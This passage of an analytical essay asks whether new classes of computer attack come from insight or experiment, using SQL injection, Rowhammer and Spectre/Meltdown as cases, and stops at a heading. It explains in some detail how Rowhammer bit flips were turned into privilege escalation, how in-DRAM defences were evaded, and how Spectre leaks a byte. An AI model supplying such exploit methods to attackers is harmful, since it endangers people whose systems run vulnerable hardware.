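# Are New Classes of Computer Attack Found by Insight or by Experiment?

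## What counts as a new attack class, and what could limit its discovery

An attack class is a family of attacks on computers that share one underlying cause and work on many unrelated products. New attack classes are rare. Researchers and companies publish tens of thousands of flaws every year, and nearly all of them repeat a cause that somebody described long ago. Occasionally, a researcher describes a cause that no defender knew to check for, and products that had passed every known check turn out to be vulnerable. How people have made these discoveries is relevant to how much faster a reasoner far better than any human could make them without new physical experiments.

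Two well-known attacks, Rowhammer and Spectre, each took both insight and experiment. In Rowhammer, a program flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading nearby memory. Measurements of memory chips on a test bench revealed the effect, but someone also had to see memory errors as a means of attack. In Spectre, a program steals secrets through work that a processor does ahead of time and later discards. Its discovery owed a good deal to people who read processor manuals closely and worked out the implications, but it was only a suspicion until someone timed a real processor.

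### Class, variant, technique and instance

SQL injection is a simple software example. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name, pasting whatever a visitor types into a command in SQL, the language most databases use. If a visitor types a quotation mark followed by their own SQL, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database runs the rest as part of the command. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, the vocabulary of a public list of software and hardware weaknesses, breaks this into four points in the code. The program reads the input (the interaction point), checks it incorrectly for dangerous characters (the crossover point), builds a query from it and sends the query to the database server (the trigger point), and the server processes the query (the activation point).

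SQL injection is an attack class because any product that builds its queries this way is open to it, regardless of who wrote the product or what it is for. The faulty search box in one shop's software is an instance, meaning a particular flaw in one product.

A variant is a new form of a known class that needs its own explanation or its own fix. For example, some programs check a visitor's text on arrival, store it, and later paste it into a second query without checking it again, because it now comes from their own database. The first check does not protect the second query, and a programmer who relied on it needs to know why. A technique is a reusable step for finding or exploiting flaws that does not by itself make a new class. For example, many faulty pages show the visitor nothing of what the database returns, but an attacker can still send the database yes-or-no questions and infer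 the answers from how long the page takes to load. The same method works against other kinds of flaw and does not add a new cause.

These boundaries are partly a matter of choice, and people have argued over them for as long as public catalogues of flaws have existed. Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, wanted a scheme in which every flaw has exactly one place, as a species has in zoology. They showed that two security flaws each fit in several places under all three of the existing schemes they reviewed. Three years later, as people were setting up CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities, Pascal Meunier made the same complaint in a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Level of Abstraction Issue* (1999). He objected to the rule that the same attack on the same software flaw makes the same vulnerability, and compared it to sorting animals by appearance,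 which biologists have found to be sometimes wrong. He added that nobody can say whether two flaws are the same without first choosing the level at which to compare them ("family, species, genus?").

The catalogues have since settled on levels, though their terms differ from the ones defined above. An entry in MITRE's list can specify up to five things: behaviour, property, technology, language and resource. A "class" specifies one or two of these and is very broad, as in "Uncontrolled Resource Consumption". A "base" weakness specifies two or three. A "variant" specifies three to five and is limited to a certain type of product, usually one language or technology. The format string flaw, which is an attack class in the sense used here, is a base weakness on that list.

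Attacks that combine several weaknesses are harder to classify. MITRE's example is symlink following, in which an attacker plants a link where a program expects its own file, so that the program opens the wrong one. This requires a predictable file name, loose permissions and a race between two programs, and removing any one of them prevents the attack. One could call that three old weaknesses, but one could also argue that nobody had much reason to treat a predictable file name as dangerous until someone had described the combination.

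A workable rule is that an attack belongs to a new class if a defender who had fixed every cause known at the time would still have been exposed to it. By this rule, the stored-text form of SQL injection is a variant of the ordinary form, because sending the visitor's text to the database separately from the command prevents both. The rule leaves some hard cases, and how they are settled affects whether new classes appear to come from insight or experiment. If classes are defined broadly, most discoveries look like small steps from something already known, and a clever reader seems able to make them without experiments. MITRE's *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory* (2009) complains that researchers can miss innovations by mistaking them for a common issue, so some classes may be older than their official dates.

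### Five steps, any of which can be slow

Discovering a class usually involves five steps. Someone notices an anomaly, meaning behaviour that the usual account of the system does not explain. Someone forms a hypothesis about the cause, then takes measurements to test whether it is real and how strong the effect is. Someone demonstrates the effect on a real system, under less favourable conditions than those of the first test. At some point, someone also has to recognise that an attacker could use the effect to cross a security boundary that the system is meant to enforce.

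With SQL injection, most of this takes minutes. A customer called O'Brien types his name and gets an error page. A programmer who reads the error message can guess the cause and confirm it with another name that contains an apostrophe. Recognizing the security consequence takes longer. The programmer sees the apostrophe as a nuisance that spoils some orders, and it takes a different way of thinking to see that a stranger can write commands for the database.

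In other cases the delay comes at a different stage. Ordinary users won't notice a memory cell that loses its contents only under one unusual pattern of reads, so the anomaly goes unseen until someone looks for it with the right equipment. A hypothesis can be slow to form when the facts behind it are split between fields. Processor designers know what a chip does ahead of time, cryptographers know how timing gives away keys, and the two groups may read different journals for years. Measurement is the obstacle when the signal is a timing difference of a few billionths of a second in a lot of noise. Even a well-measured effect, such as a flipped bit at a random place in memory, can be of little use to an attacker until someone works out how to get valuable data into that place.

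The steps need not come in this order. A researcher who starts from documents may first ask what the security consequence would be if a discarded calculation left a trace, and only then look for the anomaly. Different people may also take different steps, so more than one person can often fairly be credited with the discovery.

### Concepts and tools

The physicist Freeman Dyson addressed a similar question about science in a talk in honour of the mathematician George Green that Rickard reproduces in part. He divided scientific revolutions into those driven by new concepts and those driven by new tools. In the last five hundred years he counted seven major conceptual revolutions, six of which he tied to Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud. The seventh was the quantum revolution of the 1920s. Over the same period he counted about twenty tool-driven revolutions, with the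 telescope and X-ray diffraction as his prime examples. In his account, a concept-driven revolution explains old things in new ways, while the effect of a tool-driven one is "to discover new things that have to be explained". He thought that Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* had misled a generation into believing that all revolutions are conceptual.

Dyson's numbers are more an impression than a count, since he declined to list his twenty and gave no rule for what qualifies. His distinction is still useful for predicting whether a better reasoner could find new attack classes early. It could find many of them early if they are mostly new explanations of old facts, but if they are mostly new facts, it would have to wait for someone to build the instrument needed to observe them.

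The serious objection is that the two kinds cannot be separated. Dyson (2012), in *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?*, presented Kuhn as the champion of ideas and the historian Peter Galison as the champion of tools. But Galison (1988), in *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, argued against ranking either above the other. He wrote that philosophers of the 1920s treated observation as the foundation and theory as the changeable part on top, and that their critics after the Second World War reversed this order, so both sides assumed a fixed priority. Galison proposed three layers, theory, experiment and instruments, each with its own traditions and breaks, which overlap like courses of brick in a wall. He did not want to replace the older schemes with technological determinism. Which layer leads depends on the period. In the first years of high-temperature superconductors,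 experiment led, although theory made such materials seem so unlikely that some researchers worked on them without telling their bosses. In the string theory of the 1980s, theorists continued with no clear prospect of an experiment.

Galison's objection seems right, and one of Dyson's own examples supports it. Crick and Watson needed X-ray diffraction, but their final step was reasoning about existing data. They worked out the structure of DNA largely by building models to fit images that other people had taken. It is better to ask whether an idea or a tool brought about each step than to ask this about the whole discovery.

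The balance between insight and experiment may also depend on the field. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, largely agreed with Dyson and suggested that complexity explains the pattern, because the more layers a subject has, the less of it anyone can derive from first principles. For example, he wrote that chemists find it far harder to predict the most stable crystal form of a simple molecule than to crystallize it by trial and error. He also wrote that biology was still far from a theory of how proteins fold. AI systems have since learned to predict the folded shape of most proteins, but they trained on a large archive of structures that experimenters had already solved. Computers are hard to place on this scale. People designed them and wrote specifications for them, which should make attacks easier to find by reasoning, but a modern processor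 has billions of transistors and its makers keep much of the design secret.

### The limiting factor and how to test for it

Three inputs go into a discovery. Insight is forming a correct hypothesis from facts already available. Experiment is running or measuring a real system to learn something that the available documents do not settle. Tooling is the equipment and programs that make experiments possible or easier, such as test benches and fuzzers (programs that feed a system many generated inputs and watch for abnormal behaviour). All three are nearly always present, so we learn little from saying that a discovery "needed" one of them. The limiting factor is the input for which a small increase would have sped up the discovery the most. Strictly, identifying it requires a common unit, such as one more year of a skilled person's time spent reading, measuring or building equipment. Historical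 records are seldom detailed enough for this, so in most cases we can only rank the inputs.

Claims of this kind are also easy to make and hard to check. Galison recounts a dispute over Johann Balmer, the Swiss schoolteacher who found a formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen before anyone could explain it. The philosopher Carl Hempel described a progression from facts to theory, in which Ångström mapped the lines, Balmer put them into a formula, and Niels Bohr explained the formula. Imre Lakatos held that physics would hardly have been delayed without Balmer, because theorists from Planck to Bohr would have deduced the same results. The two accounts share the same facts but differ on how much a very good reasoner could have done without the measurement, and in hindsight either can be made to sound natural.

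Dated evidence makes the judgement less arbitrary, and four questions bring most of it out.

1. Which facts were public at the time?
2. Could a perfect reader have deduced the attack from them?
3. Which fact had to be measured?
4. How long was the gap between the anomaly and the recognition that it was a security problem?

A perfect reader here is someone who has read everything public at a given date, remembers all of it and draws every inference that follows, but cannot run anything. The second question needs the most care, because an attack seems obvious from a manual once one knows about it. The answer may be yes, no, or that the reader had good grounds to suspect the attack but no means of confirming it. Such a suspicion is less useful if the same documents support a hundred others, most of them false.

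The fourth question can mislead too. If all the facts were in print long before anyone found the attack, that suggests insight was the limiting factor. But it may be that nobody cared, either because there was nothing worth stealing or because the people who knew of the effect treated it as a reliability problem.

The discovery of SQL injection was clearly limited by insight, and only a modest insight was needed. Every SQL manual gave the rules for quotation marks, and published example programs built queries by pasting in user input. A perfect reader could have deduced the whole class from these, since the database behaves exactly as its manual describes. Experiment was needed only to check whether a particular closed product contained the mistake, which takes a single request. The delay in finding the class was a matter of years at most, because web pages that feed databases were new in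 the mid-1990s.

### Three grades of access

"Without extra physical experiments" can mean quite different things, depending on what the reasoner already has.

With only documents (manuals, papers, standards and source code), it cannot run even a timed loop. This limit is milder than it seems for open-source software, because the source code determines nearly everything the program does, and a patient enough reader can work through its execution mentally. The limit is more serious for processors. The published instruction set specifies the result of each instruction, but the microarchitecture, the chip's internal design for producing that result, is largely undisclosed.

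Ordinary machine access means the ability to run programs on commercially available computers and time the results. It rules out new equipment but still allows many measurements. A program that times its own memory reads is physically measuring a particular chip, and it can do so millions of times a second. Much of the argument depends on whether such measurements are defined as "extra physical experiments". If they are, the reasoner loses the main method of research on processor leaks. Otherwise, it has most of what many human discoverers had.

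Laboratory access adds special equipment, such as programmable memory testers, oscilloscopes and temperature control. With this access, a ban on extra experiments means that the reasoner can use only existing recordings. The usefulness of those recordings depends on what earlier experimenters varied. If they kept every chip at room temperature, the reasoner can't learn how the chips behave when hot, however carefully they study the logs.

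### Caches, speculation and DRAM

Much of the hardware evidence turns on three mechanisms.

A cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor that holds copies of recently used data. A read from the nearest cache takes about four or five clock cycles, while a read from main memory takes a couple of hundred or more, so any program with a good clock can tell them apart. Programs share caches, which lets one program use this difference to learn about another. Suppose an attacker's program and a victim's program use the same library code. The attacker removes one piece of it from the cache, waits for the victim to run, and then times a read of that piece. A fast read means the victim has just used it. If the programs share no code or data, the attacker can fill part of the cache with its own data and later check which pieces the victim's activity has pushed out. Neither program has broken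 a rule of the instruction set. The timing is a side channel, an unintended signal that reveals information about a computation. If the victim's choice of code or data depends on a secret key, the timing reveals something about the key.

Speculative execution lets a processor keep working instead of waiting for data. When a program reaches a fork whose direction depends on a value still on its way from main memory, the processor predicts the direction from past behaviour and continues along that path. A correct prediction saves hundreds of cycles. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and restarts from the fork, and under its published rules it is as if the mistaken work had never happened. Work that a processor does ahead of time and then discards, but that leaves measurable traces, is called transient execution. For example, data that the processor fetched on the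 wrong path stays in the cache after the results are gone.

DRAM, the main memory of nearly all computers, stores each bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The cells lie in rows of several kilobytes. To read any cell, the memory chip must open its whole row, which drains the charge into a set of amplifiers that then restore it. The capacitors also leak, so the chip must refresh every row before the charge fades too far to read, typically every 64 milliseconds under the DDR3 and DDR4 standards. As manufacturers packed the cells closer together, each cell held less charge. The standards of the early 2010s specified how often to refresh a row, but not how many times a neighbouring row could open between two refreshes before a cell lost its value.

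## Rowhammer: memory errors found on a test bench

The DRAM standards set no limit on how often a row may be opened between refreshes of its neighbours. In 2014 computer architects at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that chips already on sale needed one. In the most sensitive of the memory modules they examined closely, cells began to lose their values after a neighbouring row had been opened about 139,000 times, which a simple program can do in a small fraction of a second. The next year two security researchers used the effect, by then called Rowhammer, to take over a computer. Because different people measured the effect and built the attack, we can ask separately what delayed each step.

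### How opening one row drains its neighbours

All the cells in a row share a wire called the wordline. To open the row, the memory chip raises the voltage on this wire, which switches on a transistor in every cell and connects the cells to the amplifiers. To close the row, it lowers the voltage. The cycle takes about 50 nanoseconds. Each voltage change slightly disturbs the rows on either side, which makes some of their cells leak charge faster than usual.

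A single disturbance has no visible effect because the next refresh restores the lost charge, but the losses from repeated disturbances add up between refreshes. If a cell has lost so much charge by the next refresh that the amplifiers misread it, they write the wrong value back at full strength, so the error stays.

In the 2014 tests, reading a row many times while it stayed open caused no errors, because the amplifiers hold a copy of the row and serve every read from it. To make a row open repeatedly, a program has to alternate between two rows that share the same amplifiers, because opening one closes the other. It also has to clear the data from the processor's cache each time, or the reads would never reach the DRAM. Intel and AMD processors have an instruction for this that any program can use.

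*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that repeatedly opening a row caused the errors, but did not settle how. The team could not examine the inside of the chips, so they took three possible explanations from earlier research. The changing voltage on one wordline might induce a voltage on the next and partly switch on its transistors. It might speed up the flow of charge between two cells across a conductive bridge, a common manufacturing fault. Or it might drive high-energy electrons into the neighbouring row. Five years later, Mutlu and Kim reported in *RowHammer* that at least two major manufacturers had confirmed all three as potential causes.

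### A tester built for another purpose

From late 2010, the Carnegie Mellon group led by Onur Mutlu studied how DRAM fails as manufacturers shrink the cells. In 2011 and 2012, as Mutlu (2023) recalled in *Retrospective*, the group built a tester around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire by programming. In an ordinary computer, a program can only request data, and the memory controller, the part of the processor that manages the DRAM, decides when to open, close and refresh each row. The tester took the controller's place, so the group could send any command at any clock cycle or stop refreshing altogether. The group had built it to study failures such as cells losing their charge between refreshes.

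The same group was measuring errors in flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives. Reading some flash cells disturbs others nearby, and the group's experiments had shown that this caused a significant number of errors. They wanted to know how common such errors were in DRAM. This analogy was probably the most important idea in the discovery, and they could only answer the question it raised by measuring.

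Mutlu and three of his students spent the summer of 2012 at Intel, where they finished calibrating the tester. That summer they also used it to test for Rowhammer, and in their first results they found errors in many recent chips.

Some engineers in industry already knew of the effect. Kim and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that Intel had filed several patent applications on "row hammer" in 2012. The earliest became public in January 2014, while their own paper was under review. In 2023 Mutlu wrote that industry was aware of the problem in 2012, but in an interview for IEEE Computer Society's *Building the Future of Robust Computing Systems* (2025), he called that awareness "very limited" and said that his group had identified the phenomenon. He spoke of "stumbling on" it both times, and neither account makes clear whether the group first heard of Rowhammer from Intel's engineers or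 saw it on its own test bench. Some of the credit for noticing the anomaly may belong to people who never published.

The group's clearer contribution was to measure the effect across the market and publish the results. Publication took longer than it should have. In May 2013 the group submitted a paper to MICRO, a leading conference on computer architecture, whose reviewers rejected it. According to the IEEE Computer Society interview, one reviewer called the problem unimportant, and another said DRAM manufacturers should deal with it. The group tested more modules and improved its proposed fixes, and another conference, ISCA, accepted the paper for 2014. Two of the six reviewers there still voted against it, one on the grounds that industry had already solved the problem.

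### What the bench measured

Kim and colleagues tested 129 DDR3 modules made by three manufacturers between 2008 and 2014. They mounted the modules on eight FPGA boards inside a heat chamber held at 50°C. In the basic test, the tester filled a module with a known pattern, then opened and closed one row repeatedly, once every 55 nanoseconds, for twice the refresh interval before moving to the next row. After the last row, it read the whole module back and checked for changes.

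The researchers found errors in 110 of the 129 modules, including every one made in 2012 or 2013. In three of the worst modules, the smallest numbers of openings that produced an error within the standard 64 milliseconds were about 139,000, 155,000 and 284,000. The timing rules allow about 1.14 million openings in that time, roughly eight times as many as it took to cause an error in the most sensitive module.

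Several other results would have surprised a careful reader of the earlier literature. The cells that failed under hammering were largely different from the leakiest cells, which one would expect to fail first. Kim and colleagues found about a million leaky cells in each of the three modules by leaving them without a refresh for ten seconds, but only 700, 220 and 19 of these also failed under hammering. Raising the temperature by 20°C increased the number of errors by about 10 per cent in one module and changed it by less than 2 per cent in the others, although a DRAM cell's holding time falls by almost half for every 10°C. The data in the surrounding cells mattered much more. A module full of zeros or ones had at most a tenth as many errors as one in which rows of zeros alternated with rows of ones.

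The most useful result for an attacker was that the errors repeat. In each module, about three quarters of the vulnerable cells failed in all ten runs.

Kim and colleagues also produced the effect without their tester. They ran a short loop that read from two addresses on three generations of Intel processor and one AMD processor, all with the same kind of module. The Intel machines produced between 16,000 and 23,000 flipped bits, and the AMD machine produced 59. As a control, they read from a single address, which keeps one row open, and no bits flipped. The loop uses only instructions available to any program, but they ran it inside a modified memory-testing program that let them choose physical addresses directly, which an ordinary program cannot normally do.

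The researchers wrote that a malicious program could use the errors to break the separation between programs and, with some engineering, perhaps take control of the system. They left that engineering to others because they aimed to understand and prevent the errors.

### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

Less than a year later, Seaborn and Dullien (2015) did that engineering and published two attacks on the blog of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws. They said they had learned of the problem from the 2014 paper.

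Seaborn and Dullien first targeted Native Client, a Google system that let a browser run untrusted machine code. It checked the code before running it and refused anything with unsafe instructions. The check is sound only if the code doesn't change afterwards. They filled memory with approved code and hammered it until a bit flipped. They had worked out that about 13 per cent of possible flips would turn a safe instruction into an exploitable one. A Native Client program can read its own code, so their program could look for useful changes and keep hammering if it found none.

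Their other attack gave an ordinary Linux program control of the whole machine. An operating system keeps programs apart with page tables, which list the pages of physical memory that each program may use. Only the operating system may change these tables, but they are stored in DRAM as ordinary bits. If a bit flips in an entry's page number, the entry points to a different page, and the program gains access to memory that the system never gave it.

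Access to a random page would be of little use, so Seaborn and Dullien made their program request memory in a way that forced the system to fill most of the machine's memory with page tables for the program. An altered entry was then likely to point to one of these tables. Once the program could write to that table, it could give itself access to any page, including those of the operating system. The attack also depended on the errors repeating. The program first searched for a cell that flipped reliably at a useful position, then released that memory so that the system would probably put a page table there.

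This took some ingenuity, though most of the ideas behind it were old. Govindavajhala and Appel had shown in 2003 that random memory errors could let a program escape from a Java virtual machine, another system for confining untrusted code. Seaborn and Dullien wrote that many security researchers knew bit flips could be exploitable. The 2014 study supplied the missing method for causing bit flips from software, and an attack followed within months.

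Seaborn and Dullien needed no special equipment for their own experiments. They tested 29 laptops they had at hand and saw flips in 15. They also found that hammering the rows on both sides of a target worked much better than hammering only one, and on many machines it was the only way to get a flip in reasonable time. It was hard to predict from the make of a computer or its memory whether it would have flips. In one 2013 laptop model, all eight machines with memory from one manufacturer had them, but in another 2013 model, none of the four machines with memory from the same manufacturer did.

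They suspected that manufacturers had regarded Rowhammer as a reliability problem. A new standard for low-power DRAM already had two features for protecting a "victim row", though it didn't mention Rowhammer by name. Of the public material they had seen, only the 2014 paper discussed security. They argued that if manufacturers had disclosed more, someone might have recognized sooner that the problem was exploitable. If they were right, the delay came more from security researchers' lack of information than from a lack of insight.

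### Defences inside the memory chip

Computer makers first responded by refreshing memory more often. Seaborn and Dullien tested one laptop before and after an update that seemed to do this, and the time to the first bit flip rose from under five minutes to almost forty. Memory manufacturers then built a defence called Target Row Refresh (TRR) into their DDR4 chips. It detects rows that are opened unusually often and gives their neighbours extra refreshes. Some manufacturers advertised these chips as free of Rowhammer, but none published how the defence worked.

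*TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci et al., 2020) first tried every standard hammering pattern on 42 recent DDR4 modules, and none produced a bit flip. Anyone with only ordinary machine access and the published attacks might have concluded that the problem had been solved.

They moved to an FPGA tester that had grown out of Mutlu's. From patents and papers they had drawn two hypotheses, that the defence could track only a few rows at a time and that it did its extra refreshes during the regular ones, which left time for only a few. They began with one module and turned off all refreshes, which also turned off the defence. Bits flipped after about 50,000 openings, so the cells were weaker than those in the older DDR3 chips. They then brought refreshes back a few at a time while hammering different numbers of rows. With two hammered rows, one refresh command per round cut the flips from 2,866 to one,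 and two commands removed them. When they hammered more rows, the flips levelled off instead of disappearing, and they inferred from the point where this happened that the defence could track four rows. Hammering five rows under normal conditions defeated it.

A module from another manufacturer could track six rows. It also seemed to record only the first few openings after each refresh, and the row addresses mattered. Frigo and colleagues could exploit this on the tester, but got far fewer flips when they ran the same pattern on a normal computer, where a program cannot control the timing of each command so precisely. Analysing every module this way would have taken too long, so they wrote a fuzzer.

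The fuzzer hammered a random number of rows at random positions and counted the flips. The bench results limited the search to patterns of at most 28 rows, because a module can open rows about 1.4 million times between refreshes and each row needs around 50,000 openings to have an effect. After more than six hours on each module, the fuzzer had found working patterns for 13 of the 42 modules. Some patterns used as many as 19 rows. A simpler version worked on 5 of 13 phones, several of which nobody had analysed on the bench.

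The fuzzer had failed on 29 modules, and Frigo and colleagues warned that this did not make those modules safe. The chip does not report when its defence refreshes a row. To find out exactly when it does, Hassan, Tuğrul and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms*, used the natural leakage of the cells as a clock. Suppose a row always loses data after 200 milliseconds without a refresh. The experimenter writes to it, switches off the regular refreshes and waits 100 milliseconds. The experimenter then hammers some other rows, sends a few refresh commands, waits another 100 milliseconds and reads the first row back. If the data has survived, something must have refreshed the row halfway through. The regular refreshes follow a fixed schedule, so the experimenter can rule them out, which leaves only the hidden defence.

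The method requires rows whose leakage is very consistent, so the researchers checked the timing of each one a thousand times. They used the method to work out how each manufacturer's defence chose which rows to refresh, then designed patterns that drew the extra refreshes away from the rows under attack. These patterns flipped bits in all 45 DDR4 modules tested, and in some modules more than 99.9 per cent of rows were vulnerable. Some patterns caused up to seven errors in a single eight-byte word, more than the usual error-correcting memory can handle.

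The two studies tested different sets of modules, so 13 out of 42 and 45 out of 45 are not directly comparable. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that understanding the defence helped more than searching blindly for a way around it. Both studies used the FPGA tester, and the leakage method was a new idea about how to use it, so it is hard to credit either insight or tooling alone.

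The experiments here also served a different purpose from those of 2014. People designed the TRR circuit, and manufacturers' confidential documents give the number of rows it tracks. A reader with those documents could probably have found the weakness without touching a chip. Even a reader with only the public papers could have guessed that an attack using many rows might get past TRR. Kim and colleagues had pointed out in 2014 that a counter for every row would be too expensive, and that patent applications proposed to save money by following only the most recently opened rows. But the public papers did not give the number of rows tracked by any particular chip, and without it an attacker has to search.

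Later attacks came from both fuzzing and laboratory work. Blacksmith (2022) was another fuzzer, which also varied how often and when each row opened. RowPress, published by Mutlu's group in 2023, came from laboratory work on the chips. Mutlu describes it as another way that reading disturbs DRAM. It holds a row open for longer each time, so fewer openings are needed to flip a bit. The 2014 study came close to this by holding a row open through a long series of reads, but it did so only once per test and found no errors. RowPress is a hard case for the definition of an attack class, because a defence that correctly counted openings against the old threshold could still miss it.

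By the end of 2024, attacks had reached DDR5, the next generation of memory, according to the abstract of the 38C3 conference talk *Ten Years of Rowhammer* (2024). In 2025 Phoenix defeated the refresh defences of further DDR5 modules, and GPUHammer flipped bits in the memory of a graphics card. The industry had by then standardised a counter for every row, in April 2024, an option that had once looked too expensive. Mutlu expects all future DRAM chips to include these counters.

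### What a perfect reader could have predicted

Much of the information needed to suspect Rowhammer was public by 2011. Manufacturers had known that memory cells disturb one another since the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip, and they tested for it before shipping. One published production test, called "hammer", wrote to each cell a thousand times and checked that the neighbouring cells had not changed. The DRAM standards gave the refresh interval and the minimum time between openings of a row, which together allow about 1.3 million openings between refreshes. Someone who had read both the test and the standards could have noticed that a program might disturb a cell over a thousand times more often than the test did. The processor manuals described the instruction for clearing the cache, and the 2003 work on Java had shown what an attacker could do with a flipped bit.

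That is good reason for suspicion, but the same documents were also consistent with safe chips, and for years the chips may well have been safe. The 2014 study tested eleven modules made before mid-2010 and found no errors in them. The earliest modules with errors dated from mid-2010 for one manufacturer and from June and September 2011 for the other two, and these dates coincided with new versions of the chips. Someone who deduced Rowhammer in 2009 would probably have been wrong about the memory then on sale, and could not have learned from any public document when chips became vulnerable.

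The threshold therefore had to be measured, and its value determined whether an ordinary program could reach it. Kim and colleagues recorded about 12 million memory accesses per second on their Intel machines. That is roughly 750,000 in 64 milliseconds, or 375,000 for each of two rows, well above the 139,000 openings that a module of the same type needed. The AMD machine made about half as many accesses, not far above the threshold, which may help explain why it produced only 59 flips. If the threshold had been half a million, none of these machines could have reached it this way. Anyone who knew the threshold could have calculated that ordinary programs could cause bit flips.

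Each new generation of memory needs a new measurement, as the defence that Kim and colleagues recommended shows. Each time a row closes, the memory controller refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability *p*. The chance that a particular neighbour gets no refresh in *N* openings is (1 − *p*/2)^*N*. With *p* at 0.001 and *N* at 100,000, this is about 2 in 10²², which is negligible. By 2021 Hassan and colleagues were citing a threshold for DDR4 of about 10,000 openings of each of the two neighbouring rows, or 20,000 in total. With the same *p*, an attack would now succeed about once in 22,000 attempts, and a program could make that many within minutes. The formula still works, but an engineer who relied on the old threshold would have chosen too small a *p*.

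It is still uncertain how common the effect is among computers in use. The 2014 study tested modules on a bench, and Seaborn and Dullien warned that their laptops were not a representative sample. The 38C3 abstract calls this one of the biggest unanswered questions about Rowhammer, because nobody had done a large survey in the ten years after its discovery.

A public attack followed fairly quickly once the anomaly was known. Intel's engineers knew of it by 2012, and Seaborn and Dullien published their attack in March 2015. For much of that time, the patent applications were secret and the academic paper was in review. The people who made the discovery were limited mainly by what they could measure. Mutlu's group began to get results the same summer its tester was ready, and another year of reading probably would not have helped.

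Whether a much better reasoner could have found Rowhammer earlier depends on what it had access to. With only documents, it could have listed Rowhammer among many plausible suspicions but could not have confirmed it. With access to ordinary computers, it could have tested the suspicion without an FPGA, since Seaborn and Dullien's program ran on laptops. A negative result on one machine would have proved little, but each test takes little effort, and a reasoner that kept trying recent machines would probably have found a bit flip. The oldest laptop in which Seaborn and Dullien saw one was a 2010 model. The reasoner could therefore have found Rowhammer a year or two before Mutlu's group did, and perhaps four years before the first public attack.

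## Spectre and Meltdown: reading manuals and measuring caches

The researchers who found Spectre and Meltdown in 2017 used ordinary computers and programs that timed their own memory reads, and one of them started from Intel's manuals. Both attacks take secrets from work that a processor does ahead of time and then discards. A careful reader would have had a much better chance of predicting Spectre, because it follows from features that nearly all fast processors share, while Meltdown depended on a design decision in certain chips that outsiders could learn about only by testing them. People often treat the two as one discovery because the researchers announced them together in January 2018.

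### How Spectre reads a byte

Suppose a program keeps a list of sixteen numbers and returns any of them on request. Before it looks up a position, it checks that the position is within the list. Without this bounds check, someone could ask for the five-millionth number and receive whatever is stored at that point in memory, such as part of a password.

Kocher, Horn and colleagues showed in *Spectre Attacks* how to learn that number even though the check works correctly. In their example, the program multiplies the number from the list by 4,096 and reads a second, larger table that many bytes from its start. The number is one byte, which has 256 possible values, so the table takes up one megabyte.

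The attacker first makes a series of valid requests, which train the processor's branch predictor for a request that passes the check. The attacker then clears the table and the length of the list from the cache, and requests the position of a secret byte far outside the list. The processor can't finish the check until the length arrives from main memory. In the meantime, it proceeds as if the request were valid and reads the secret byte.

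Say the byte is 75. The processor multiplies it by 4,096 and requests the data at offset 307,200 in the table. When the length arrives, the check fails and the processor discards the results, so the program never outputs the byte. But the data from offset 307,200 is still in the cache. The attacker times a read at each of the 256 possible offsets, and only the read at 307,200 is fast. Dividing by 4,096 gives 75, and the attacker moves on to the next byte.

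On one Intel laptop processor, Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes a second this way, with fewer than one error in 10,000. At that speed, a 512-byte key could be read in about a twentieth of a second. They also ran the attack from a web page in Chrome. Google had made the browser's clock less precise to discourage timing attacks, so the researchers had a second thread count down continuously and used the count as a clock.

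This form of Spectre is called bounds check bypass. In another form, branch target injection, the attacker makes the processor mispredict where a jump leads. Programs often compute a jump's destination as they run, and the processor predicts it from earlier jumps. The attacker's program repeatedly jumps from a matching address to the same destination. When the victim reaches its own jump, the processor briefly runs the victim's code at that destination. The attacker chooses a destination where that code reads a secret and leaves a trace in the cache. Correctly written programs are vulnerable even if they contain no bounds check like the one above.

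Both forms have the same underlying cause, but each needs its own fix, so in the terms used here they are variants of one class. Kocher and colleagues attributed the cause to a combination of several widely used features, not to a mistake in any one of them. Intel (2018) likewise maintained that the attacks do not imply that a processor is working outside its specification. Intel had a commercial reason to say this, but it is a fair claim about Spectre, because the published rules specify the results of instructions and the processor produced the correct results.

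### How Meltdown reads the kernel's memory

In a Spectre attack, the victim's code reads the secret, while in Meltdown the attacker's program reads it directly from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Operating systems used to list the kernel's memory in every program's page tables, marked off limits, to save time when switching between programs and the kernel. If a program tried to read that memory, the processor raised an exception and handed control to the operating system.

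A modern processor starts instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, often out of order, but makes their results final in program order, a step called retirement. It raises an exception only when the offending instruction retires. By then it may already have run some of the instructions that follow, and on a vulnerable chip these receive the forbidden value. If one of them uses the value to choose which table entry to read, it leaves the same kind of trace as in Spectre. The published attack copied kernel memory at 3.2 to 503 kilobytes a second, depending on the machine.

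Hill, Masters and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities*, traced Meltdown to some processors' delay in handling exceptions and permissions, which was common to most Intel processors of the time. AMD's processors also speculate and are vulnerable to Spectre, but when a read fails the permission check, they do not pass its value to later instructions. Intel and AMD chips run the same programs and follow nearly the same published instruction set. It forbids the processor from ever giving a program the protected value as a result, but does not specify what the processor may do with that value before the exception.

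Even the discoverers had trouble saying which chips were affected. The first preprint of *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) described Meltdown as specific to Intel, while the later version described it as affecting many Intel and some ARM processors.

The two attacks also need different defences. Operating systems can prevent Meltdown by leaving nearly all of the kernel out of a program's page tables while the program runs. This does not stop Spectre, because the victim in a Spectre attack reads memory that it is allowed to read.

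### What was public before 2017

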